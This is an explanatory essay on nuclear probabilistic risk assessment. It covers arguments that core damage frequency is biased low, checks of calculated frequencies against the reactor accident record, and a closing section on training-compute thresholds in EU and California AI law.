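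The NRC kept the numerical boundaries the same but changed some of the descriptions. White now means "low" significance instead of "low to moderate", and Yellow means "moderate" instead of "substantial". In April 2026 the NRC also moved the line between minor problems and Green findings, to make the distinction more objective.

The staff had planned to redesign the performance indicators, which are figures that owners report every quarter, such as the number of emergency shutdowns. Better indicators could have made up for some of the lost inspections. The staff dropped the plan after the industry said the staff already had access to the plant data they needed. One commissioner called this "a missed opportunity" in a published vote. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) records that the agency had also suspended parts of its yearly review of the oversight process for 2024 and 2025 because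 Congress had ordered a similar review.

The commissioners have asked for an assessment of how all these changes work together, with a target date of December 2028. The staff may restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly, but they will rely partly on the smaller inspection programme to notice a decline.

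## The mathematical argument that core damage frequency is biased

Under NRC policy, analysts should make a PRA as realistic as they can, without deliberately biasing the result high or low. *On the Optimistic Bias of Core Damage Frequency* (2021), a preprint by Wortman, Kee and Kannan, argues that the result is biased low whatever the analyst intends, because of the way the calculation combines initiating events with protections. In its subtitle, the paper calls for regulators to drop CDF from their requirements. If the argument is right, the NRC has been judging licence changes and inspection findings with a figure that is too low by an unknown amount.

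### The missing term

Core damage happens when an initiating event arrives and the protections are not working. Two quantities therefore matter at any moment: the rate λ at which initiating events are arriving, and the unavailability u, which is the chance that the protections are down. Both change over time. The calculation that Wortman and colleagues attack takes the long-run average of each and multiplies the two:

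calculated CDF = (average of λ) × (average of u)

The true rate is the average of the product, which is generally a different number:

true CDF = average of (λ × u) = (average of λ) × (average of u) + covariance of λ and u

Covariance measures whether two quantities move together. Here it is positive if the protections tend to be down when events arrive fastest, negative if they tend to be up at those times, and zero if there is no such tendency. In the preprint's notation, X is 1 when the protections work and 0 when they don't, E stands for an expected value, and the result is

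CDF − λ(1 − E[X]) = lim(t→∞) (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ cov(1 − Xₛ, λₛ) ds

The left side is the error in the calculated figure. The right side is the covariance, averaged over a very long time.

Telephone engineers have known about this problem for decades. Someone who checks an exchange at random moments will usually find free lines, but most callers ring at busy times and find fewer. Initiating events are like the calls, and average unavailability is like the result of the random checks.

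Wortman and colleagues then argue that the covariance is never negative, so the calculated figure can be too low but not too high. They also argue that nobody can measure the covariance. The rate λ at a given instant depends on everything that has happened so far, and no instrument records it. A plant that has never had a core damage accident provides no direct data on how often its protections fail when needed.

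### Calm weather and storms

Suppose a plant spends 99 percent of its time in calm weather and 1 percent in storms, with these invented numbers:

| Weather | Share of time | Initiating events per year | Chance that protections are down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 99% | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Storm | 1% | 10 | 1 in 100 |

Within each kind of weather, events and protections are independent. The averages are:

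average of λ = 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.199 per year

average of u = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000199

Multiplying them gives the calculated CDF, while the true one multiplies first and then averages:

calculated CDF = 0.199 × 0.000199 ≈ 0.00004 per year

true CDF = 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00101 per year

The true rate is about 25 times the calculated one, and the covariance accounts for the whole difference of 0.00097. The calculated rate meets the NRC's objective of 1 in 10,000, but the true rate is ten times that objective. The chance that the protections are down is 1 in 5,000 at a random moment but 1 in 200 when an initiating event occurs, because half of all initiating events come during storms.

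The error also distorts comparisons. Suppose the owner can afford to halve the unavailability in one kind of weather.

| Improvement | Fall in calculated CDF | Fall in true CDF |
|---|---|---|
| Halve unavailability in calm weather | 25% | 0.5% |
| Halve unavailability in storms | 25% | 50% |

The product of averages makes the two improvements look equally good, although the first is almost worthless. So subtracting one CDF from another, as the NRC does for licence changes, doesn't necessarily remove this kind of error.

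### What event trees already do

A competent analyst would not treat this plant with a single multiplication. A PRA computes each accident sequence separately, with failure probabilities that allow for what has already gone wrong. With one event tree for calm weather and one for storms, the calculation becomes:

| Event tree | Events per year | Chance that protections fail | Core damage per year |
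|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.099 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Storm | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.199 | | 0.00101 |

This is the true rate because the analyst has used the failure probability that applies when each kind of event occurs, which includes the covariance without calculating it separately. The preprint's formula therefore describes a cruder calculation than most PRAs perform.

That objection is serious, but it only works if the analyst knows that protections fail 1 time in 100 during storms. Engineers learn many failure rates from routine tests, most of which take place in calm weather. If the analyst put the calm-weather figure of 1 in 10,000 into both trees, the total would be 0.00002, which is 50 times too low and even further off than the product of averages. Engineers would be very slow to discover the mistake from operating experience, because storms cause an initiating event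 at this plant only about once in ten years. By the 3/N rule, it would take 300 such events without a failure, or about 3,000 years of operation, to rule out a failure chance above 1 in 100. All American reactors together had run for about 3,800 reactor-years by the end of 2013.

The same problem can also reappear inside a single tree. The example plant from the start loses its grid connection 0.05 times a year, its generators fail 1 time in 100, and its steam-driven pump fails 1 time in 10. Suppose the generator figure comes from tests in ordinary weather, but one grid failure in ten is due to a hurricane, when the generators fail 1 time in 5. Then this tree's contribution is

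0.045 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.005 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.000145 per year

That is nearly three times the original 0.00005. The analyst can give hurricanes their own tree, then separate weak hurricanes from strong ones, but each split leaves less data for each branch. The bias in a real PRA comes from the variation left within each category. This bias may be small, and the preprint does not estimate it for any actual plant.

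### Maintenance in good weather

To show that the covariance is never negative, Wortman and colleagues start from the fact that an initiating event either damages protections or leaves them as they were. They infer that when the rate of events is higher, protections must be worse, or at least no better.

The starting point is true, but the inference doesn't follow. It concerns the instant at which an event arrives, while the covariance depends on the state of the protections at all times, and people change that state for their own reasons. Kee (2024), in *Comments on the ADVANCE ACT implementation*, a submission to the NRC, himself mentions the seasonal measures that plants take against hurricanes. Suppose an owner does all its maintenance in calm weather and returns everything to service before a storm. Protections are then down 1 time in 1,000 in calm weather and 1 time in 10,000 in storms:

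calculated CDF = 0.199 × 0.000991 ≈ 0.00020 per year

true CDF = 0.099 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00011 per year

The covariance is now negative, and the calculated figure is almost twice the true one. Investigations can also lower the covariance, because a plant that has had more events may end up with better protections if its owners find and remove a fault after each one.

For severe natural hazards, a positive covariance still seems more likely. A flood or earthquake can damage the grid and the backup equipment at the same time, and operators can't schedule maintenance to avoid earthquakes. This is a judgment about particular hazards and doesn't prove that the covariance is positive for all reactors.

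### Damage from the event itself

The formula also leaves out some of the risk that the preprint is most concerned about. It pairs the rate of events with the state of the protections just before an event arrives. A generator that works perfectly until a flood reaches it therefore counts as available. Wortman and colleagues associate the covariance with events that knock out working protections, but it actually measures whether protections tend to be down already when events are likely. Damage from the event needs a term of its own:

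true CDF = average of (λ × u) + average of (λ × (1 − u) × d)

Here d is the chance that the event disables protections that were working. If each storm in the example has a 2 percent chance of doing so, the extra term is about 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.002 per year. The true CDF triples to 0.003 per year, but the covariance does not change.

Wortman and colleagues cite Fukushima, where the tsunami disabled 12 of 13 emergency diesel generators. Generators there had started after the earthquake cut off the grid and were running when the water arrived. Their unavailability before the tsunami was tiny, so d accounted for almost all the danger. In a footnote to *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, Wortman and Kee (2022) acknowledge that an initiating event may itself damage the protections, and warn that this makes estimates perilous.

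Adding the term strengthens their case against the product of averages, because d can't be negative. It is a weaker objection to event trees, in which the failure probability after an earthquake is supposed to include the damage the earthquake does. The difficulty is again in estimating that probability correctly.

### Components that fail together

Suppose an earthquake has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking each of two pumps, and one pump is enough to cool the core. If the pumps fail independently, the plant loses cooling 1 time in 100. If they always fail together, it loses cooling 1 time in 10. Assuming independence gives a lower risk in this case, but a higher one if the plant needs both pumps. It would then lose cooling 19 times in 100 if the pumps fail independently, compared with 10 times in 100 if they always fail together. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu, in *Evaluation of Correlated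 Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis*, warn that such all-or-nothing assumptions can hide important contributors to the risk or exaggerate the risk.

For everyday equipment failures, analysts often use a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that have a cause common to the whole group. If each of two generators fails 1 time in 25 and the beta factor is 0.23, then

chance that both fail = 0.23 × 0.04 + (0.77 × 0.04)² ≈ 0.01

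This is the 1 in 100 used for the example plant, compared with 1 in 625 if the failures were independent. The multiple Greek letter model extends the idea to larger groups by adding factors for the chance that a shared failure affects a third or fourth component. The alpha-factor model instead uses the share of failure events that involve one component, two components, and so on.

These factors rest on little evidence. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, give the industry's alpha factor for two diesel generators as 0.0138, meaning that about 1.4 percent of failure events affect both. At that rate, the 52 generator failures in the historical record they used would include less than one shared failure on average. They simulated 40 years of fatigue and maintenance for one brass coupling in the generators' oil system and got an alpha factor of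 0.0023. The coupling accounted for only one of the 52 failures, so including the new value lowered the overall factor by 1.6 percent, to 0.0136. Most of the uncertainty in their simulated value came from the chance that workers would repair the coupling badly.

Kee now thinks that the usual treatment of shared failures may bias CDF upwards. In July 2026, Kee and Cheng argued in *Reassessing Nuclear Risk Assessment Using Marked Point Processes and Discrete-Event Simulation* that staff find most faults during tests and maintenance and remove the cause before an initiating event occurs. Static models leave this out, they argued, and so overestimate the probability of simultaneous failures.

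None of these factors solves the storm problem by itself. An alpha factor estimated from failures in all conditions is an average over those conditions, and it may be wrong for the day of the hurricane.

### Whether a constant CDF exists

Before discussing bias, Wortman and colleagues ask whether a plant has a constant CDF at all. In their analysis, it does only if the gap between the number of accidents so far and the number expected from the changing rate becomes negligible in the long run. They say this requires both the initiating events and the protections to reach a steady state. They doubt that this happens, because climate change alters the weather, earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, and engineers keep finding and removing ways for the protections to fail.

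The first and third reasons are sound. The second needs more support, because a process in which events trigger others can still have a steady long-run rate, as long as each event triggers fewer than one other on average. Aftershocks matter more for the covariance, because they arrive when the first shock may already have damaged the plant.

Siu and colleagues accept that plants change over the years. They assume a steady state only for the time of the analysis, so CDF is an estimate of the current rate of core damage and can be defined without assuming an infinite future. An old CDF may therefore no longer describe the plant.

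The preprint's mathematical conditions are stricter than they need to be. They require X itself to settle to a limit with probability one, but it would be enough for the average of X over time to settle. Since X is always either 0 or 1, it can settle only if the protections eventually stay up or stay down for ever. This excludes a plant whose pumps keep failing and whose workers keep repairing them at a steady pace, even though its long-run accident rate can be well defined.

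The preprint also moves from a claim about almost every individual history (almost-sure convergence) to one about the expected value across all possible histories. This step is valid for X, which never exceeds 1, but it can fail for λ, which has no upper limit. For example, if every possible history contains one burst of extra accidents, and later bursts are rarer but larger, the burst's effect on the long-run average fades in any single history. The average across all histories can still stay high, because at any date a few of them have just had an enormous burst.

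A condition called uniform integrability rules this out. It holds if λ has any upper bound, even a million initiating events a year, so it is easy to establish for a real reactor. Ergodicity, which requires the averages over one plant's long history to match the averages across many plants' histories, is harder to guarantee. If some plants have a permanent hidden flaw and others don't, the expected value averages two rates and may not match the rate at any actual plant.

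These problems don't affect the basic formula. At any moment, the expected value of λ × u is the product of their expected values plus their covariance, and this holds without any limits.

### Failures nobody has discovered

*A Note on Probability Quantification for Protective System Efficacy Analysis* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2022) puts more weight on failures that nobody knows about yet. Its example is the South Texas Project, where an electrical fault shut down a reactor on 18 December 1995. Three of the 57 control rods stopped less than three inches short of full insertion. The rods had passed their drop test after the last refuelling. Investigators found that radiation had made the fuel assemblies prone to buckling, which nobody had recognized as a problem in that type of reactor. The reactor stayed safely shut down because its designers had given it more control than it needed.

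An analyst working the day before would have left this failure out of the PRA. No accident sequence has a negative frequency, so omitting one can only make the calculated CDF too low. This argument is much simpler than the one about covariance, and splitting the event trees more finely does not remove this bias. At Davis-Besse, leaving out the corroded head made the one-year estimate about 12 times too low.

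Wortman and colleagues go further and claim that the probability of such failures is not well defined given what engineers know today. Their mathematics doesn't establish this. They accept that the time of discovery has a probability in the complete model, and standard theory then guarantees that it also has one given today's information. But engineers lack a reliable way to find its value. Kaplan and Garrick proposed an "other" category for such failures, and Kee rejects their defence of it. Any figure for the category would be weakly supported, but leaving it out is worse because that is equivalent to setting the figure at zero.

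### A biased method and a wrong figure

Even if a method is biased low, a CDF calculated with it may be too high, because the inputs also have errors. Siu and colleagues write that some conservative assumptions are inevitable in a PRA. Analysts usually start with pessimistic assumptions for every scenario and refine them only for the scenarios that appear important, so the estimated frequencies of minor scenarios can stay too high. Early PRAs relied on expert judgment to estimate how often initiating events occur, and later statistics showed that those estimates were too high.

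In the storm example, an analyst who drew a separate tree for storms but cautiously assumed that protections fail 1 time in 20 would report a CDF of 0.005, five times the true rate. Another who missed a serious failure mode might report a figure five times too low. Wortman and Kee show only that certain omissions lower the result, not that quantitative risk analysis is "unconditionally" optimistic, as they claim. One has to compare published figures with the record of accidents to find out whether they are too low overall.

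Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the 2021 preprint. The most relevant later work comes from Kee himself. The preprint concluded that nothing could correct the bias, but Kee and Cheng propose simulating a plant over time, with initiating events whose rate depends on the plant's condition. This would remove the assumption that the preprint criticized, although it needs a lot of computing power and detailed maintenance data. Citing a 2023 journal article by Kee and Wortman, they still expect unknown failures to cause an unavoidable optimistic bias, both in their own method and in PRA. They therefore keep the argument about undiscovered failures but not the claim that the covariance can't be dealt with.

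### The case for prescriptive rules

Wortman and colleagues conclude that prescriptive regulations would protect the public better than regulations based on PRA. Kee credits prescriptive rules, with their safety margins and defence in depth, for the good record of American reactors. He also thinks a plant's owner shouldn't be able to answer "probably" when a regulator asks whether the plant has its required protections.

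The storm example supports them up to a point. One of the NRC's design criteria requires important safety equipment to keep working through natural phenomena such as earthquakes. If a rule like that made the protections as reliable in storms as in calm weather, the true CDF would fall from 0.00101 to 0.00002, and the covariance would drop to zero without anyone having to measure it. Margins can also help against failures that nobody predicted, as they did at South Texas.

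But a rule has to specify how large a storm or earthquake the equipment must survive, and choosing that size involves judging how often worse ones occur. Rule writers can also overlook hazards, just as analysts can, and before Three Mile Island they paid too little attention to small leaks. Siu and colleagues give another example from around 1990, when a French PRA showed that the risk of core damage while a reactor is shut down or at low power could be comparable to the risk at full power. Kee agrees that PRA is useful for finding weaknesses in a design, but he objects to basing oversight on the resulting estimate.

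CDF would still have some use even if the preprint's claim were entirely correct. If the true rate is always higher than the calculated one, a plant with a calculated CDF of 1 in 1,000 certainly misses an objective of 1 in 10,000, while a plant with a calculated CDF of 1 in 100,000 might or might not meet it. A regulator could therefore refuse a licence or investigate a plant because its figure was high, but could not approve one just because its figure was low.

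## Calculated frequencies against the record of reactor accidents

The record of accidents can show, within limits, whether published core damage frequencies are too low overall, which the covariance argument cannot. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, several researchers divided the number of core damage accidents by the total years reactors had run. Siu and colleagues collected their results, which range from about 100 to 2,000 accidents per million reactor-years. PRAs of American plants give 4 to 100 per million, with a median of about 50, so the two ranges meet only at about 100.

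That collection came out of a project that George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, started in 2013. Critics had complained that PRA figures were far below the rate in the accident record, and that PRAs had not predicted the Fukushima accident.

### Which accidents to count

Most of the spread comes from the choice of accidents. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are on nearly every list. Some lists add Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit where part of the fuel melted in 1966. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) leaves out experimental reactors but includes smaller meltdowns at commercial ones. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France, where 50 kilograms of fuel melted in 1969 and one fuel channel melted in 1980. Another was at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989.

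| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reactors at Fukushima, compared only with boiling-water reactors that have similar containments | 3 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Accidents at any reactor that ever supplied a grid, including early and experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 760 |
| Significant fuel melting at commercial reactors | 8 | 15,247 | 520 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 390 |
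| Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three reactors at Fukushima | 6 | 15,400 | 390 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 4 | 15,400 | 260 |

The top row is the least convincing, because anyone who picks a reactor type after seeing it fail will get a high rate. The lowest published figure, 100 per million, covers only American plants at inland sites and is based on close calls as well as accidents.

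Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because each of the three reactors also contributed its own operating years to the total. That is right for estimating an average rate per reactor. But the usual formulas for uncertainty apply only when accidents are independent, and one tsunami caused all three. Counting them separately in those formulas overstates the evidence against a low rate.

### Expected and observed accidents

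At the American median of 50 per million, 15,400 reactor-years should have produced

0.00005 × 15,400 = 0.77 accidents

If accidents are independent, the chance of exactly n of them is

P(n) = e^(−0.77) × 0.77ⁿ / n!

This gives a 0.7 percent chance of exactly four accidents and a 0.013 percent chance of exactly six. A fairer test uses the chance of at least as many accidents as occurred.

| Accidents | What the count includes | Chance of at least this many at 50 per million | At 100 per million |
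|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 4.3% | 20% |
| 4 | Fermi 1 as well | 0.8% | 7% |
| 6 | Fermi 1, and Fukushima as three | 0.015% | 0.5% |

So the record fits badly with a worldwide average of 50 per million. It fits much better with an average of 100 per million, unless Fukushima counts as three accidents.

However, 50 per million is an estimate for American plants over roughly the past two decades, and this calculation applies it to every reactor in the world since the 1950s. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design with no American counterpart. American light-water reactors, the ordinary water-cooled type, had one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. At 50 per million, the chance of at least one was about 17 percent, so the accident is unremarkable. Siu and colleagues estimate from this record that the American rate is about 300 per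 million, but their 90 percent range runs from 10 to 800. We therefore can't tell from the American record alone whether American PRAs are right.

### The regulator's reply

Siu and colleagues conclude that worldwide accident counts are "too coarse for formal regulatory decisionmaking purposes", because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable. PRA estimates for American boiling-water reactors alone differ by more than a factor of ten, and plants abroad vary more. Owners have also changed their plants after accidents and after PRAs revealed weaknesses. The average American CDF was about 100 per million reactor-years in the mid-1990s, twice the recent figure, though better modelling explains some of the fall.

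The NRC used this argument during the renewal of Davis-Besse's licence. The owner had analysed which safety improvements were worth their cost, and a member of the public objected that it should have based the CDF on worldwide accidents. The NRC's staff answered in 2015 that this would ignore differences between plants and lessons from past accidents. The choice of figure matters because a CDF eight times higher makes preventing the same share of accidents worth eight times as much. But an owner needs a model of the plant, not a worldwide average, to decide whether to spend the money on generators or on flood barriers.

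The reply is partly circular, because much of the evidence that plants differ and have improved comes from PRAs. The NRC does have independent evidence from its studies of pumps, valves and other components, which found failure rates generally consistent with those used in PRAs. For whole safety systems, PRA estimates agreed reasonably well with operating records for four of the five types compared, and the fifth had too little data. These checks support the probabilities used in event trees, but they cannot show whether a PRA has left out an entire type of accident.

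Siu and colleagues do see some use for accident counts. A large gap between the counts and the PRA estimates can prompt analysts to re-examine their usual practices, especially if they also study how the accidents happened.

### What Fukushima's operator had calculated

Fukushima Daiichi had six reactors on Japan's Pacific coast, and three were running on 11 March 2011. After a tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators, those three lost cooling and melted down.

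The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had done PRAs. According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to an American study of the accident, these PRAs gave a CDF of about 1 per million reactor-years at full power, and roughly a tenth of that during most stages of a shutdown. They covered only accidents that began inside the plant, so they had no event tree for a tsunami. They included total loss of power at one reactor, but because analysts had modelled each reactor separately, they assumed that it could draw electricity from a neighbouring reactor. In the accident, no neighbouring reactor had power to supply to reactors 1, 2 and 3. A generator at reactor 6 survived, and workers used it to supply reactor 5.

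A missing tree can make the total far too low. If, for illustration, a wave high enough to flood the generators arrives once in 1,000 years on average and leads to core damage half the time, the tsunami alone adds 500 core damage events per million reactor-years, which is 500 times TEPCO's total.

Japanese analysts had no agreed guidelines for a tsunami PRA, although they had adopted some for earthquakes in 2006. In 2003 the regulator had decided to leave PRAs to the owners' discretion. The civil engineering society's 2002 method for tsunamis used chosen scenarios without probabilities, and the society was still developing a probabilistic method in early 2011.

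TEPCO did consider tsunamis. In 2006 it reported a trial of the new probabilistic method on its Fukushima sites, which it describes as a check on whether the method was applicable. In 2008 it also made a trial calculation based on a 2002 opinion by government earthquake researchers that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the offshore trench. The calculation gave a wave of up to 15.7 metres at a plant whose defences allowed for about 6. TEPCO's managers treated the scenario as hypothetical and asked the civil engineering society to study it. The company could have included the tsunami in its estimate, with a wide range, but left it out.

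The gap also existed in the United States. The National Research Council found that only a few American plants had PRAs that covered external floods, although American PRAs included other external hazards to varying degrees.

### Raju's test

Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, asks how probable it is that the true accident rate is as low as manufacturers calculate for their reactors. He starts by treating every possible rate λ as equally likely, then uses Bayes' theorem to update on n accidents in T reactor-years. The probability that the true rate lies below some figure λ₀ is then

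P(λ < λ₀) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + xⁿ/n!), where x = λ₀T

When x is small, this is close to xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!. For the French company Areva's EPR, a newer design with a calculated CDF of 0.7 per million, x is 0.0108. With six accidents, the probability is

0.0108⁷ / 5,040 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸

With eight accidents, the result is 5 × 10⁻²⁴. The starting assumption hardly matters, because assuming instead that the rate is equally likely to fall in each factor-of-ten range would raise the six-accident result about 650-fold and still leave it negligible.

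Raju concludes that the record provides "overwhelming evidence" that the PRA method is seriously flawed. But he tests figures for new designs against accidents at much older reactors. With 100 per million, the top of the American range, the same formula gives a probability of about 1 in 1,000 for six accidents and about 7 percent for three. A PRA also might not have counted the melting of one fuel channel at Saint-Laurent as severe enough to be core damage.

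He anticipates the objection about old reactors. In a second model, the accident rate falls exponentially as the industry gains experience, and the probability for the EPR with six accidents rises only to 1 × 10⁻¹¹. However, he assumes safety has improved by at most a factor of 50. If today's rate were 0.7 per million, the initial rate could have been no more than 35 per million, and the whole history should have produced about 0.14 accidents. The model therefore rules out the EPR's figure almost by assumption. It also describes gradual improvement across an industry, whereas a design that cools itself by gravity might improve safety suddenly.

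Raju also lets safety vary by region. He supposes that French reactors are twice as safe as those elsewhere. In his model, this is equivalent to the rest of the world having run its reactors for twice as long without any more accidents. Even then, the probability that the EPR meets its calculated frequency of large releases is only 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. This adjustment allows for French operators being better, but not for the EPR being a different kind of machine.

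Raju also cites the behaviour of reactor suppliers. Indian law caps compensation for a nuclear accident at about 25 billion rupees. One reactor design in India has a claimed CDF of 0.1 per million. At that frequency, the expected compensation is 2,500 rupees a year, a trivial sum for a power station. Yet foreign suppliers refused to sell reactors to India while they might be liable. Raju infers that they don't believe the calculated frequencies. That may be true, but a supplier could also refuse because a court might ignore the cap, or because a very unlikely accident could bankrupt it.

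### Counting losses as well as accidents

Because there have been so few core damage accidents, some researchers have turned to smaller events. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018) first compare calculated frequencies with the accident record, as is usual. At a frequency of 100 per million reactor-years, they expect about one core damage accident in the history of nuclear power, but they count three to five. At 10 large releases of radioactivity per million reactor-years, they expect 0.1 but count two to four. They call the gaps worrying but admit that such small numbers cannot support broad conclusions.

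They then use 99 events between 1952 and 2009, each of which killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. The losses follow a power law:

P(loss ≥ S) = C / S^0.7

Under this law, a loss ten times larger is only about five times rarer. Events costing over $1 billion were about 100 times more frequent than risk curves from the 1970s predicted. The rate of events fell by roughly 70 percent after Chernobyl, but the relative frequency of large and small losses did not change detectably. Sornette and colleagues suggest that failures cascade, with each stage multiplying the damage of the one before, and that event trees miss some of the paths.

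Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, use a larger set of 174 events. They find that after Three Mile Island, the median loss among events costing at least $20 million fell to $77 million, from $283 million before 1980, but the largest losses became relatively more common. Fukushima alone accounts for almost 60 percent of the damage in the data set. They put the current rate of events costing at least $20 million at 2 to 3 per 1,000 plants per year, and estimate a 50 percent chance of another loss as large as Fukushima's within 50 years. They warn of "tremendous estimation uncertainty", and the 50 percent estimate uses their highest event rate and most pessimistic assumption about extreme losses.

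These results don't test CDF directly, because the events include accidents at mines, fuel factories and other facilities without a reactor core, and the predicted curve that Sornette and colleagues use dates from the era of the Reactor Safety Study. The change in losses is still relevant to regulation, because a fall in small incidents may be weak evidence of a lower risk of disaster. A regulator who sees incidents falling should therefore be careful about relaxing its defences against rare disasters.

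Wheatley and colleagues also answer the objection that every plant is different. They note that insurers' clients all differ too, and learn from their accidents, yet insurers find stable patterns in the losses. This is a fair defence of estimating an average, but it is less help in judging a single plant. Car insurers also have millions of accidents to work with, far more than the number of reactor accidents.

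### Whether anything could refute the method

In *Disowning Fukushima* (2013), Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues that nuclear experts keep their credibility after accidents by explaining why each one doesn't count against them. He sorts these explanations into four defences. The interpretive defence is that the assessment did not fail, for instance because the tsunami was larger than the plant was designed for. The relevance defence is that the plant or its regulator was unusual. The compliance defence is that people broke the rules, and the redemption defence is that experts have since fixed the error.

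The NRC has used versions of all four defences. Siu and colleagues make the interpretive defence when they write that an accident by an unlikely route does not necessarily make a PRA wrong. They also make the relevance defence, that plants differ, and the redemption defence, that plants have improved. The NRC used the compliance defence after Davis-Besse, when it replied that any risk assessment assumes accurate information from the owner.

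Drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, Downer argues that at some point contrary evidence has to count against a theory. He does not claim that the defences are false. He accepts that assessments differ and improve, and that scientists shouldn't drop a theory at the first contrary result, since someone who measures the boiling point of water as 98°C probably has a bad thermometer.

A defence is legitimate if it could have failed. "Our plants are different" is a good reply if analysts can show that their PRAs included the hazard others missed. For floods, most American plants could not have passed that test in 2011. "We have fixed it" is a good reply if analysts then use the new models to find problems at plants that have not yet had an accident. So Downer is right about how these replies can work together, but he hasn't shown that each of them is an evasion.

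The total CDF is also almost impossible to refute simply because core damage accidents should be so rare. At 50 per million reactor-years, 400 reactors should have one such accident in 50 years, on average. If that estimate were correct, there would still be an 8 percent chance of three or more separate accidents in that time, and a 2 percent chance of four or more. Few governments would wait for four accidents before questioning the estimate. Aviation can discover errors in its estimates sooner. Raju notes that Boeing expected the batteries on its 787 to vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000.

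Downer and Ramana (2020) go further in *Empires built on sand*, arguing that any doubt about the assessment of a reactor is also a doubt about the reactor, because engineers rely on the same knowledge to design it and to assess it. This is often true, as it was for the tsunami at Fukushima. But engineers can also add safety margins because they know their understanding is incomplete. At South Texas in 1995, a margin kept the reactor safely shut down despite a fault that no assessment had included.

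### How long a clean record must be

Supporters of nuclear power sometimes point to years without an accident. The Reactor Safety Study called it "significant" that some 200 reactor-years had passed without a meltdown, but by the 3/N rule that record excludes only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. In 2011, India's prime minister praised an "impeccable" record of 335 reactor-years. Raju calculates that even 394 accident-free reactor-years give only 33 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year.

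The 3/N rule comes from the zero-accident case of his formula:

confidence that λ < λ₀ = 1 − e^(−λ₀T)

To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the right side must equal 0.95, so

T = ln(20) / 0.00001 ≈ 300,000 reactor-years

That is about 20 times the operating experience the world's reactors had accumulated by the early 2010s. A single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 reactor-years. All the reactors would also have to be alike and stay that way. If plants have changed too much for old accidents to count, as the NRC argues, then old accident-free years can't count either.

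A design with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 should pass, but it would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through the required 300,000 reactor-years without an accident. To have a 95 percent chance, its true rate would need to be about 1 in 6 million.

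## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Lawmakers who wanted a number for AI chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can count these operations directly and estimate them before the model exists, whereas nobody can confirm a CDF of 1 in 100,000 by counting accidents. A compute threshold is a legal line at some number of operations. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵, and California set one ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

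### How to count the operations

The models behind chatbots contain billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, computers use them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, then adjust each parameter slightly to improve the prediction. For every parameter and every token, this takes about two operations for the prediction and four for the adjustment, so

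training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nearly four times Europe's threshold but less than half of California's.

Someone with access to the data centre can also check the count from the number of chips, their speed, how fully they are used and how long they run. Suppose a developer has 25,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40 percent of that capacity does useful work. Together the chips do 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, so they reach 10²⁶ after 10 million seconds, or about 116 days.

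Deciding which compute to count is harder. After a first stage called pretraining, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. California's law counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. But a small model can also learn from a larger one's answers, a method called distillation, and gain abilities that its own training compute would not have produced.

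### Europe's presumption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models available. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

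The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties still apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It then considers other evidence, such as the model's benchmark scores and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

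### The American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to an article in the National Law Review, anyone who trains such a model must publish a report on it at or before deployment. Developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before have the heaviest duties, including publishing a yearly framework that explains how they manage the most serious risks. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer that does not comply.

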